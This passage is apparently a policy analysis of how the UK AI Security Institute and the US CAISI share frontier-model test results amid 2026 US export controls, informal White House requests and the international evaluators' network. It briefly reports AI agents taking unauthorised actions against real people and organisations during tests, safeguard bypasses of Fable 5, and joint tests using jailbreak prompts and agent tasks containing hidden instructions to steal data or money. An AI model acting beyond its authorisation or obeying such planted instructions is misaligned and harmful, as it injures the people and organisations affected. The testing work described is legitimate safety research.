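The compact will also need American agreement, because the G20 works by consensus. Washington might see mandatory incident reports or outside checks on developers as the burdensome foreign regulation that CAISI is supposed to resist. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, expected the British and American governments to clash over regulation, but also reported that the White House had just restored AISI's access to unreleased American models. The two governments could evidently disagree in public about rules and still settle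 a practical question about testing.

Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. His government's latest budget provides £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. The Prime Minister's Office gave no separate figure for AISI.

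### Does a narrower mandate mean less sharing?

When a change of government or mandate leads an institute to stop studying a subject, the institute has no new findings on that subject to share. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, makes a broader argument about "securitisation", in which governments come to treat an issue as an existential threat and hand decisions to a smaller circle, with less debate and disclosure than in ordinary politics. It counts the changes at both AISI and CAISI as signs of securitisation. If this is right, findings should become harder for outsiders to obtain even when the institutes study the same dangers as before.

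"Narrower" describes the British change better than the American one. Lutnick gave CAISI several prominent tasks, such as assessing rivals' systems and opposing foreign regulation, so its mandate became wider in some ways and changed direction in others. Its output since then does not support a simple link between the mandate and openness:

| Date | Change at CAISI | Published work |
|---|---|---|
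| June 2025 | New mandate | |
| April 2026 | One director fired; Fall takes over | Test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, carried out that month |
| July 2026 | Fall resigns; Raman becomes acting head | Joint test of Kimi K3 with AISI |
| August 2026 | Congress asks why reports on models have stopped | |
| October 2026 | New name in use | Guidance on incidents, with the NSA and CISA |
| November 2026 | Press reports an informal line to the White House | Draft guidance on uplift studies |

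CAISI stopped publishing reports on how particular models performed, but it has continued to publish guidance, so the Associated Press's report in November that it had stopped publishing its research was too broad. The October document carries a label that allows anyone to pass it on without restriction, the reverse of originator control. NIST then opened a draft on test methods, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), to public comment until February 2027. Reports on particular models are more sensitive than guidance, so this pattern is what one would expect from an institute that had become more cautious.

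The mandate is a weak explanation for that caution. CAISI published reports on models for more than a year after Lutnick's statement and then stopped, while its tasks stayed the same. The timing fits better with the loss of its director and with the June 2026 executive order on government access to new models, which relies on a classified threshold. The White House reporting line may also have contributed, but the Associated Press described it only as recent, so it may have begun after the reports stopped. Outsiders can't separate the effects of these changes because there is only one institute to study and so much changed within a few months.

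Britain's experience is further evidence against a simple link between political change and sharing. After the change to "security", the AI Security Institute (AISI) published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends across two years of model tests. According to its list of posts, it also disclosed the incident in which its own test agents had acted against real people and organisations. Its links with companies grew closer too. The British government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all include commitments to work with AISI.

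Some of this would probably have happened anyway, since an institute with two years of tests has more to report than a new one. AISI also had far more money than CAISI and no comparable turnover in its leadership. Still, AISI shows that an institute with a security mandate can publish a good deal.

The evidence so far covers only what institutes publish, which outsiders can count. An institute could publish less and send its allies more, or the reverse. The best public evidence on exchanges between the UK and US institutes is their joint work. In late 2024, when neither had yet changed its mandate, they tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release and published the results. In July 2026 they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

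Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. The institutes wrote as if the model could not yet be downloaded, so they seem to have finished the joint test within eleven days. They could hardly have done this without staff in regular contact and a quick way to clear the text in both governments. CAISI also lost its director that month, which suggests that working relations between the two staffs do not depend heavily on who is in charge.

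Which model is tested may matter as much as the speed. The institutes jointly tested an unreleased American model in 2024 and a publicly available Chinese model in 2026. A joint report on a rival's product suits CAISI's mandate and harms no American company, so it is poor evidence that CAISI would share a damaging result about an American model before release.

### How a security mandate could increase sharing

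A security mandate may move sharing into classified channels instead of ending it. Allied intelligence services already have vetted staff, secure networks and agreed rules on who may pass information on, which a civilian science office generally cannot use. If a government treats AI testing as security work, it can use these channels to send a close ally its most sensitive results, such as a working method for getting around a model's safeguards. The risk of a leak (p in the earlier calculation) is then much smaller, so an exchange that was too dangerous by ordinary means may become worthwhile.

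Both institutes have some of the necessary connections. AISI already passes findings to national security partners. CAISI's mandate includes working with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and its October guidance shows that it does so.

But Lutnick's statement gives CAISI the lead only in unclassified evaluations. If American officials classify a result, another agency such as the NSA may well control it and pass it to its British counterpart, GCHQ. AISI would see it only if GCHQ or the British government chose to share it, and under originator control AISI would need American consent to tell anyone else. Sharing between the two countries could therefore increase while sharing between CAISI and AISI declined.

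The public evidence for this route consists of organisational links, mandates and jointly written guidance, and is therefore indirect. None of it records a classified test result passing from one government to the other. Because the channel is meant to be secret, the lack of such a record is only weak evidence against the idea that results are shared this way. But the secrecy also means that officials can claim cooperation is flourishing in private and nobody can check.

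Most of the Network would gain little from classified channels. Its four Five Eyes members could use existing arrangements, but Kenya and Singapore would probably learn of a classified finding only if its owners released a public version.

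## What happened when Washington restricted foreign access to American models in 2026?

In 2026 the American government twice restricted foreign access to new American models. In June the Commerce Department issued a binding order imposing export controls on two Anthropic models. In September a White House office informally asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them.

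Both measures applied to companies, and neither governed what an institute could send abroad. They are therefore direct evidence about what an institute can receive, but only indirect evidence about what it chooses to share. Access still limits sharing, because AISI cannot share results from a model it never tested. In August, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Reuters that the institute had early access to almost every frontier model, as Sandle reported.

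| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs an executive order on early government access to models |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disables both worldwide |
| 26 June | Selected American organisations regain Mythos 5; OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
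| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| Early August | The administration completes its framework for early access but does not publish it |
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 without AISI testing |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Opus 5.5; OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 24 September | Politico reports the request to hold models back from AISI |
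| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed it |

### The executive order of 2 June

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up a system for examining new models. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA led the work.

The agencies had to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends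 mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that lobbying had cut the access period from 90 days. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

The order does not define "trusted partners", so AISI could not tell from the text whether it was one. Even if it was, it might have to wait for the US government to finish its review. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March, gives the US government the full 30 days, and launches on 5 April. AISI would have five days to test the model, instead of 35 if both governments had started together. AISI and CAISI seem to have needed up to eleven days for their joint test of Kimi K3, which covered only hacking skills. The developer could postpone the launch, but it would lose sales. American review can therefore prevent most foreign testing before launch, even if no one refuses foreign institutes access.

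If a model arrives late, AISI may not know whether the framework caused the delay, because the threshold is classified and AISI may not know whether the model is above it.

The order also affects what American agencies can pass on. Developers provide access on condition that the government respects confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. The agencies may share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order doesn't mention allied governments or CAISI, although it gives a consulting role to the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. A result about a covered model may therefore start out as classified information, controlled by the NSA and subject to a company's conditions. CAISI would need permission from both the NSA and the company before sending it to London.

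### The export control directive of 12 June

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. The letter cited national security without giving details. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press story, called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

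The order led to a worldwide shutdown because it restricted access by nationality rather than location. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in Boston as an export to that person's home country, so blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to know the citizenship of every user. A payment card or an internet address may indicate where customers are, but not whether a customer living in Paris is American or French. Business accounts are harder still, because one contract may cover thousands of employees. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality. Anthropic had to comply at once, and it disabled both models for all customers, including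 Americans.

Allied politicians objected quickly. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). A European Commission spokesman said such measures should not discriminate against partners. The EU had lost access to Mythos only days after Anthropic offered it.

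AISI almost certainly lost access too, because most of its staff are presumably foreign nationals under American law. It had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, along with the US government and private organisations. As Anthropic described it, the directive covered access to the models, not information about them, so AISI could still tell partners what it had learned before 12 June, subject to whatever it had promised Anthropic. Without access, though, it could not check those findings or run new tests.

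The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June Anthropic said the government had allowed it to release Mythos 5 to a select group of trusted companies and agencies. These were all American, as Chatham House noted, so AISI was not included. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models after a review of the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned more slowly, as Anthropic worked with the government to add international partners. AISI had regained access by some point in July, when it ran cybersecurity tests with agents built on Mythos 5.

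Washington lifted the directive 18 days after issuing it. Ferren, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, titled an article *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself*. Chatham House thought the rapid changes were themselves a problem because they confused markets and hindered international cooperation on AI.

### Did AISI's published finding prompt the directive?

AISI had published that it found ways past Fable 5's safeguards, and the directive followed within days. SiliconANGLE reported that the two were believed to be connected but said the link was unclear. It also described a different explanation from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials to warn them that Amazon's researchers had obtained information from Fable 5 that could be used in cyberattacks.

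Most of the evidence suggests that Amazon's warning prompted the restrictions. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reports that White House officials cited Amazon's finding when they rejected Anthropic's arguments. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also attributes the decision to Amazon, but qualifies this with "apparently". These accounts are not fully independent, because the Examiner and SiliconANGLE both relied on the Journal. They also differ on which model's safeguards Amazon got around, Fable 5's or Mythos 5's.

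Anthropic's statement gives some separate support. The company said that the government had offered only verbal evidence and that, as the company understood it, someone had told officials about one potential way around the safeguards. This fits a private warning from Amazon better than it fits AISI's finding, which was already public, so officials who relied on it could have pointed Anthropic to it. AISI's finding may still have made officials more inclined to believe Amazon, because a respected government institute had reached a similar conclusion about the same safeguards.

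David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that before issuing the directive, the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined. The Washington Examiner, citing Politico, reported that Amodei argued in three calls with officials that the finding did not amount to a full bypass of the safeguards. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. A tester's report may have started the dispute, but the disagreement between Anthropic and the White House helped lead to the export control.

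Amazon's call is a more likely cause of the June directive than AISI's publication, and if the call was the cause, AISI would have lost access even if it had stayed silent. The directive is therefore a poor argument for publishing less. AISI would have reason to be more careful next time if its publication had prompted the directive and so helped to cut off its own access.

Anthropic argued that no company can yet build perfect safeguards, and that recalling models over narrow weaknesses would essentially halt new releases across the industry. If a single finding can lead to a recall, developers may see each outside tester as a commercial risk, and a company might respond by inviting fewer testers or demanding more control over what they publish. There is little sign that OpenAI did so. In August AISI's testers caught agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models taking unauthorised actions,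 and around the same time OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic did withhold its next Mythos model, but no public evidence shows that it did so to punish AISI for its findings.

Washington put more direct pressure on its own institute. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who directed CAISI to stop publishing its reports. If accurate, this explains CAISI's later silence on particular models better than its director's departure does. The instruction evidently allowed exceptions, because CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July.

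### From a binding order to informal requests

The next restriction also involved Cairncross's office. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied the next day, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". The government cleared a broad release on 8 July.

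*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the directive against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so later requests were voluntary in name only. The timing supports this, since OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 while Anthropic was still under restrictions. But outsiders cannot know whether OpenAI would have agreed anyway, out of concern about the model's hacking skills or to stay on good terms with the government.

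The framework that the executive order called for has not cleared this up. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), the administration met technology companies on 4 August to finalise the review process, which covers only "closed" models that developers keep under tight control. It did not publish the details. CNBC had reported in July that companies would need government approval for their lists of early partners. An official responded that companies took part voluntarily and that the administration was not approving releases, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

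*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in mid-October that it was unclear whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This is the most important gap for foreign institutes. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are one critic's view. But RUSI independently counted the order and the directive as the clearest signs yet of securitisation.

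### The September request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American organisations did receive it. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist and aligning themselves with the Trump administration.

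AISI also had no easy way to test Mythos 5.1 after launch, because Anthropic made it available only to a set of American organisations. In April, AISI had found that an earlier version, the Mythos preview, was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A comparable test of Mythos 5.1 would have shown other governments how much the danger had grown.

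On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American agencies had tested them. Kelly quoted a senior official as saying "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

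Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. In its announcement of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had said it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper report that cites Politico, says the companies did not object to the request. It adds that Trump had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. This suggests that security was not the administration's only concern.

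The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

It is less clear how the September request relates to Mythos 5.1. Butcher and Kommersant both present Anthropic's decision as a response to the request, but the model came out more than three weeks before Politico reported the request. The White House may have made the request well before the press learned of it, or made a separate one about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may also have decided on its own to exclude AISI, after its experience in June. Its statement about working with the government makes some official involvement likely, but does not show that anyone had told the company to exclude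 AISI.

AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before launch fits awkwardly with the official explanation. If the policy applied to "every new frontier model", AISI should not have received Astra until American agencies had finished with it. The agencies may have finished early enough for AISI to test it before launch. Alternatively, the policy may have applied only to models above the classified hacking threshold, or officials may have enforced it unevenly. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the request, the framework and the threshold are all secret.

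Some analysts thought Britain should expect more models to be withheld. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come" and said that any British strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On this view, a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The Next Web was more cautious, suggesting that the withholding might be an isolated decision and that the next launch would show whether it was.

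### The reversal in October

The White House relented sooner than McBride's prediction suggested. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that it had again allowed AISI to receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Butcher, Narayan had lobbied privately for this. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, described a softer American stance on international AI safety. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

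Narayan's lobbying may have caused the reversal, but the only evidence is that the reversal came afterward. American agencies may just have finished their reviews, in which case access would have returned anyway. The administration was also becoming more willing to ask things of developers in general.

The news of the reversal came from one newspaper, the Telegraph, which Butcher, Kommersant and Reuters all relied on. Trump's representatives and the companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. There is now better evidence that access returned. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the successor that Anthropic launched in November, and discussed it in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December. This suggests that the exclusion from Mythos 5.1 was temporary, at least for Anthropic's models. It doesn't establish whether AISI received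 Mythos 5.1 later, or had any access to Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna before they launched on 22 September.

The length of the interruption is also uncertain. Politico reported the request 17 days before the Telegraph reported its reversal, but the events themselves may have been closer together or further apart. If the interruption began with Mythos 5.1, it had lasted 40 days by 11 October.

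### How the two restrictions differed

| | June directive | September request |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Commerce Department | Office of the National Cyber Director |
| Legal force | Binding | None on its own |
| People excluded | All foreign nationals, and in practice all users | AISI |
| Timing | After launch | Before American review was complete |
| Stated reason | An unspecified national security concern | Securing American systems first |
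| End | Formal removal after a review | A reversal that the press reported |

The directive did far more immediate damage, but foreign governments could see what had happened. Anthropic announced it on the day it arrived, customers complained, and the Commerce Department eventually had to lift it formally. The shutdown also affected American customers, so people in the United States had their own reasons to want it to end.

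The September request took nothing away from American users, so there was less domestic pressure to withdraw it. It also required no legal procedure or public explanation. AISI might learn of such a request only when an expected model failed to arrive, and it might then mistake a government decision for a company's choice. But the White House could also drop the request quietly, without admitting a mistake. For an institute predicting whether it will have results to share next month, an informal request is harder to detect than an export control, but it may be easier to negotiate away.

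Each restriction also affects institutes that never had access. Suppose AISI planned to send the Japanese institute a summary of its results on a new model. If the White House holds the model back, AISI has no results to send, even though it has not decided to share less and the White House has not mentioned Japan. The Japanese institute may be unable to distinguish this from a British refusal to share.

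AISI might also share less with the rest of the Network to protect its own access if American officials worried that British findings would spread. This is a plausible effect of depending on another government's permission, but neither interruption produced public evidence of it.

### Should the home government review a model first?

The security case for reviewing models at home first is strongest for models that are good at finding software flaws. Such a model can help both defenders and attackers, so a government has reason to let defenders use it first. Under the June order, a clearinghouse would use this head start to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm that they are real, and help distribute fixes. Agencies would also make defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, available to organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

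Giving foreign testers early access raises the risk of a leak, and the American government is particularly responsible for American companies and the systems its citizens depend on. A short delay for AISI could therefore be reasonable even if American officials trust it completely.

After the June directive, Chatham House argued that limiting access for foreign safety institutes and allies does not prepare the United States for a worldwide crisis involving AI, such as a financial crash, and weakens the "evidence base and trusted cooperation" that governments would need. A government that has never seen good evidence about a model may react too late to a warning or refuse to believe it.

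This objection is persuasive for cyberattacks, because much of the same software is used on both sides of the Atlantic. If American agencies find a flaw and the software maker releases a patch, attackers can study the patch to identify the flaw, which exposes foreign hospitals and banks that have not yet installed it. An attack on a British bank could also spread to its American partners. But the US government could warn Britain about particular flaws without giving AISI the model, so Chatham House's objection is weaker when a review comes with prompt warnings to allies.

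Excluding AISI also deprives the United States of a capable tester. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. AISI's work on earlier models suggests that it may find weaknesses the American reviewers missed. If it can't test a model until launch, attackers may find those weaknesses at about the same time.

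Excluding foreign testers may protect American models less than it seems to. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If he is right, withholding a model from AISI closes one route but not the more important one, which is theft from the company. Testers who only send queries to a model on the company's servers have no copy to steal, though they may learn dangerous things about it. Chatham House adds that restrictions on valuable technology never fully prevent its spread. The American review process also does not cover open models, some of which AISI had found to be only months behind the leading closed ones in hacking skills.

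The stated reason, securing American systems first, is weaker outside cybersecurity and mostly doesn't apply to biology. A government can repair software within 30 days, but it can't do much in that time to protect people against a new biological weapon. If a model gives dangerous help with biology, a foreign institute's tests are useful from the start, and American agencies gain little by working alone. Detailed results could still leak, which might justify limiting who sees them.

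It is also hard to apply to models already on sale. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had launched two days before Politico reported the request. If the White House still wanted AISI to wait, the institute was being denied special access to products that customers could already use. Some restriction might have made sense because versions with weaker safeguards would still have been sensitive, but the case for a complete hold was weak.

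The June directive is the hardest to justify on security grounds. It came after the launch, when many foreigners had already used Fable 5, and it also took both models away from American defenders. The September request is easier to justify because the government wanted to examine new models before partners did. Its main weakness was that it had no public time limit. A fixed delay of a few weeks for models with exceptional hacking skills would give American defenders most of the benefit. An open-ended hold would keep adding to the harm that Chatham House described, as other governments planned their defences with older evidence.

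## Why do some partners receive more than others?

Even when no government is blocking access, an institute shares more with some foreign partners than with others. The whole Network receives test methods and some findings about released models. A few close partners can also expect warnings and sensitive reports that an institute would hesitate to send to nine recipients. Political closeness explains part of the difference, but a partner's legal powers, intelligence ties and ability to run tests also matter.

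### What the Network has tested together

The Network has published three joint tests. Members carried out the first in November 2024, the month the Network launched, and the second in February 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. They published the third in July 2025.

In the February test, members checked whether models' safeguards hold up in languages other than English (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Members produced more than 6,000 new translations of prompts in nine languages, including Cantonese, Kiswahili and Telugu. Singapore's institute then ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Some prompts asked for help with crimes, and others tried to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards. A third model judged the answers, and human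 annotators in each country checked its judgments.

Safeguards were usually a little weaker than in English, though within about 10 to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against attempts to trick the model. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes warned the user but then gave part of the harmful instructions.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third test, which concerned AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Its staff gave two models a set of simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one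 about 23%. These figures overstate the danger somewhat, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using a tool incorrectly. The models used as judges disagreed with the human annotators in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient.

Britain led a separate strand on hacking. AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models on Cybench and InterCode, two public sets of hacking tasks, to see which test settings change the results.

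Little of this was sensitive. Members took most of their tasks from public datasets and were more interested in the methods than in the scores. They were still cautious about linking results to models. The report on the language test names both models but labels the results "Model A" and "Model B", so readers cannot tell which had the weaker safeguards. The report on the agent test doesn't name the models.

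Members also learned different amounts from the same exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* compares the roles of all ten members and finds that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute translated and annotated material in Kiswahili, and for the agent test it wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them. Its researchers are credited as co-authors, but there is no record that they ran a model. An institute that only annotates answers depends on the one running the test to change the settings, follow up a strange answer or repeat the work when a new model comes out. The study does not establish whether Kenya could have run the tests alone, so the division of work may reflect convenience, a lack of capacity, or both.

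The United States is not among the participants in either the language test or the agent test, although the Australian Government says it attended the Network's meeting in July 2025. The language test took place four months before Howard Lutnick gave CAISI its new mandate, so the mandate can't explain why the Americans were absent from that test, but the change of administration in January might.

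### The move to measurement science

CAISI hosted the next meeting, in San Diego in December 2025, alongside a major AI research conference. Members confirmed the Network's new name there, and Britain became its coordinator.

Measurement suits both Britain and the United States because they can agree on how to run a test even though they gave different reasons for the work. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, emphasised public trust, which the UK government considers vital to AI adoption. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to advocate for American interests.

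The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what members agreed on after San Diego. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain their results are. Members left open what information evaluators should share or withhold. The November 2024 mission statement had left the same question to each member's judgment.

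Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under the Network's new initials, NAAIMES. It advises outside evaluators on running existing tests that software can grade. For example, it recommends that evaluators who adjust their prompts to get the best performance from a model divide up the test questions. They can experiment on a handful, use 70 to 80% to refine the prompts, and keep the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. If they refine the prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, they may overestimate the model's performance.

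The guidance covers only one of the four techniques that AISI described in 2024, fixed sets of questions, although, according to the document, much of its advice also applies to agent tests. It also excludes the interpretation of results, even though the mission statement included a commitment to seek shared approaches to it. Two institutes could therefore follow the guidance exactly, get the same score, and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

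The change of focus may have preserved the Network by avoiding disputes. The best evidence for this is that an American administration hostile to global governance of AI hosted a meeting and publicised the outcome. But American officials had also attended the July 2025 meeting, under the old name, so they might have stayed anyway. The Network had little sensitive content to lose from the change, because its joint tests had relied heavily on public material.

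*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* counted the same three published joint tests in November 2026, so the Network's members had gone 16 months without publishing a new one. That was a loss, because joint tests had produced findings about how models behave as well as advice on how to test them. Members may return to harder subjects, since they plan to work next on guidance for testing agents.

The guidance also has some value for bilateral sharing. If two institutes record their settings the same way, each can understand and check results the other sends privately. Without those settings, a partner that receives a low score can't tell whether the model is weak or the testers used poor prompts.

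Britain's role as coordinator gives AISI influence over this work, and the institute took responsibility for turning the San Diego discussions into guidance. *Safer together*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, warned that a secretariat based permanently in one country could seem biased to other members, while one that rotated could lose institutional knowledge with each move. Britain's control over the guidance seems limited, because the document builds heavily on American guidance from NIST and also draws on Singapore's.

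### What Britain promised the United States and Canada

The British-American memorandum of April 2024 went much further than anything the Network has agreed, because it covered model access and staff exchanges. But it gives neither side a right to any particular result. It makes exceptions for national laws and company contracts, and governments normally use this kind of document to record intentions without creating legally enforceable duties. If CAISI stopped sending results to AISI, Britain would probably have no legal remedy.

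Britain's newest bilateral arrangement is with Canada. The two countries first announced a partnership on AI safety in May 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work:

- They will work on security standards that both countries can recognise.
- They will improve information sharing, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting where appropriate.
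- Their institutes will hold regular exchanges on the capabilities and risks of frontier models and on test methods, and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests.

The most important addition is the reference to the Five Eyes, which gives officials a recognised route for sensitive material. Britain would need to arrange another secure route before sending the same material to South Korea, even if South Korea's testers were as good as those in the Five Eyes countries.

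The governments promise only to "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated tests. The announcement does not mention access to unreleased models or a deadline for passing on warnings, and it is not presented as legally binding. Canada now has a better channel for getting information from Britain, but Britain still decides what to share.

The renewal came at a time of close political agreement. In September, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, signed a call at the United Nations for control of frontier models, and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, gathered ministers from like-minded countries to discuss AI safety. Andy Burnham announced his plans for the G20 the same month. This political agreement probably made the renewal easier, but the institutes had already been partners for more than two years, and the intelligence alliance is far older than that partnership.

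*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), argues that evaluators should disclose enough for others to understand and trust a result. Canada's institute would still withhold the datasets behind tests on biological, chemical or cyber risks, and what testers learn about defeating safeguards, as the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains. This advice is about reporting in general, but a close ally may well need some of the withheld material, and the Five Eyes channel gives Britain and Canada a way to exchange it.

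### Did a trade dispute stop AI cooperation?

The Technology Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States is a useful test of whether trade disputes affect what institutes share. Donald Trump and Keir Starmer signed it in September 2025, during Trump's state visit. Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026) describes the deal as an informal memorandum covering nuclear energy, quantum technology and AI. The AI part included joint research, exports of models and data centres, and common standards. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, who saw the deal as a way to export America's "world-class tech stack".

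The two governments had explicitly tied the deal to trade. According to ITPro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground*, its memorandum depended on "substantive progress" towards the Economic Prosperity Deal, a wider trade agreement from May 2025. In December the United States suspended the technology deal. BBC News' *Negotiations over US-UK tech deal stall* (2025) attributes the delay to American concerns about wider British trade barriers. TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* reports that Kratsios confirmed Britain had to make progress in the trade talks first. The Americans objected to British restrictions on their farm products, to the Online Safety Act, and to a 2% tax on large technology companies' British revenues, which raises about £800 million a year.

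*US-UK tech prosperity deal talks resume* (Miller, 2026) reports that talks restarted in February 2026, mainly on nuclear and fusion energy. *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, 2026) announced that by September the governments were ready to sign agreements combining AI, computing and fusion research. In late October Kirkwood still considered the revival partial. The governments had not settled their differences over the tax or online safety, and companies had abandoned some investments linked to the deal.

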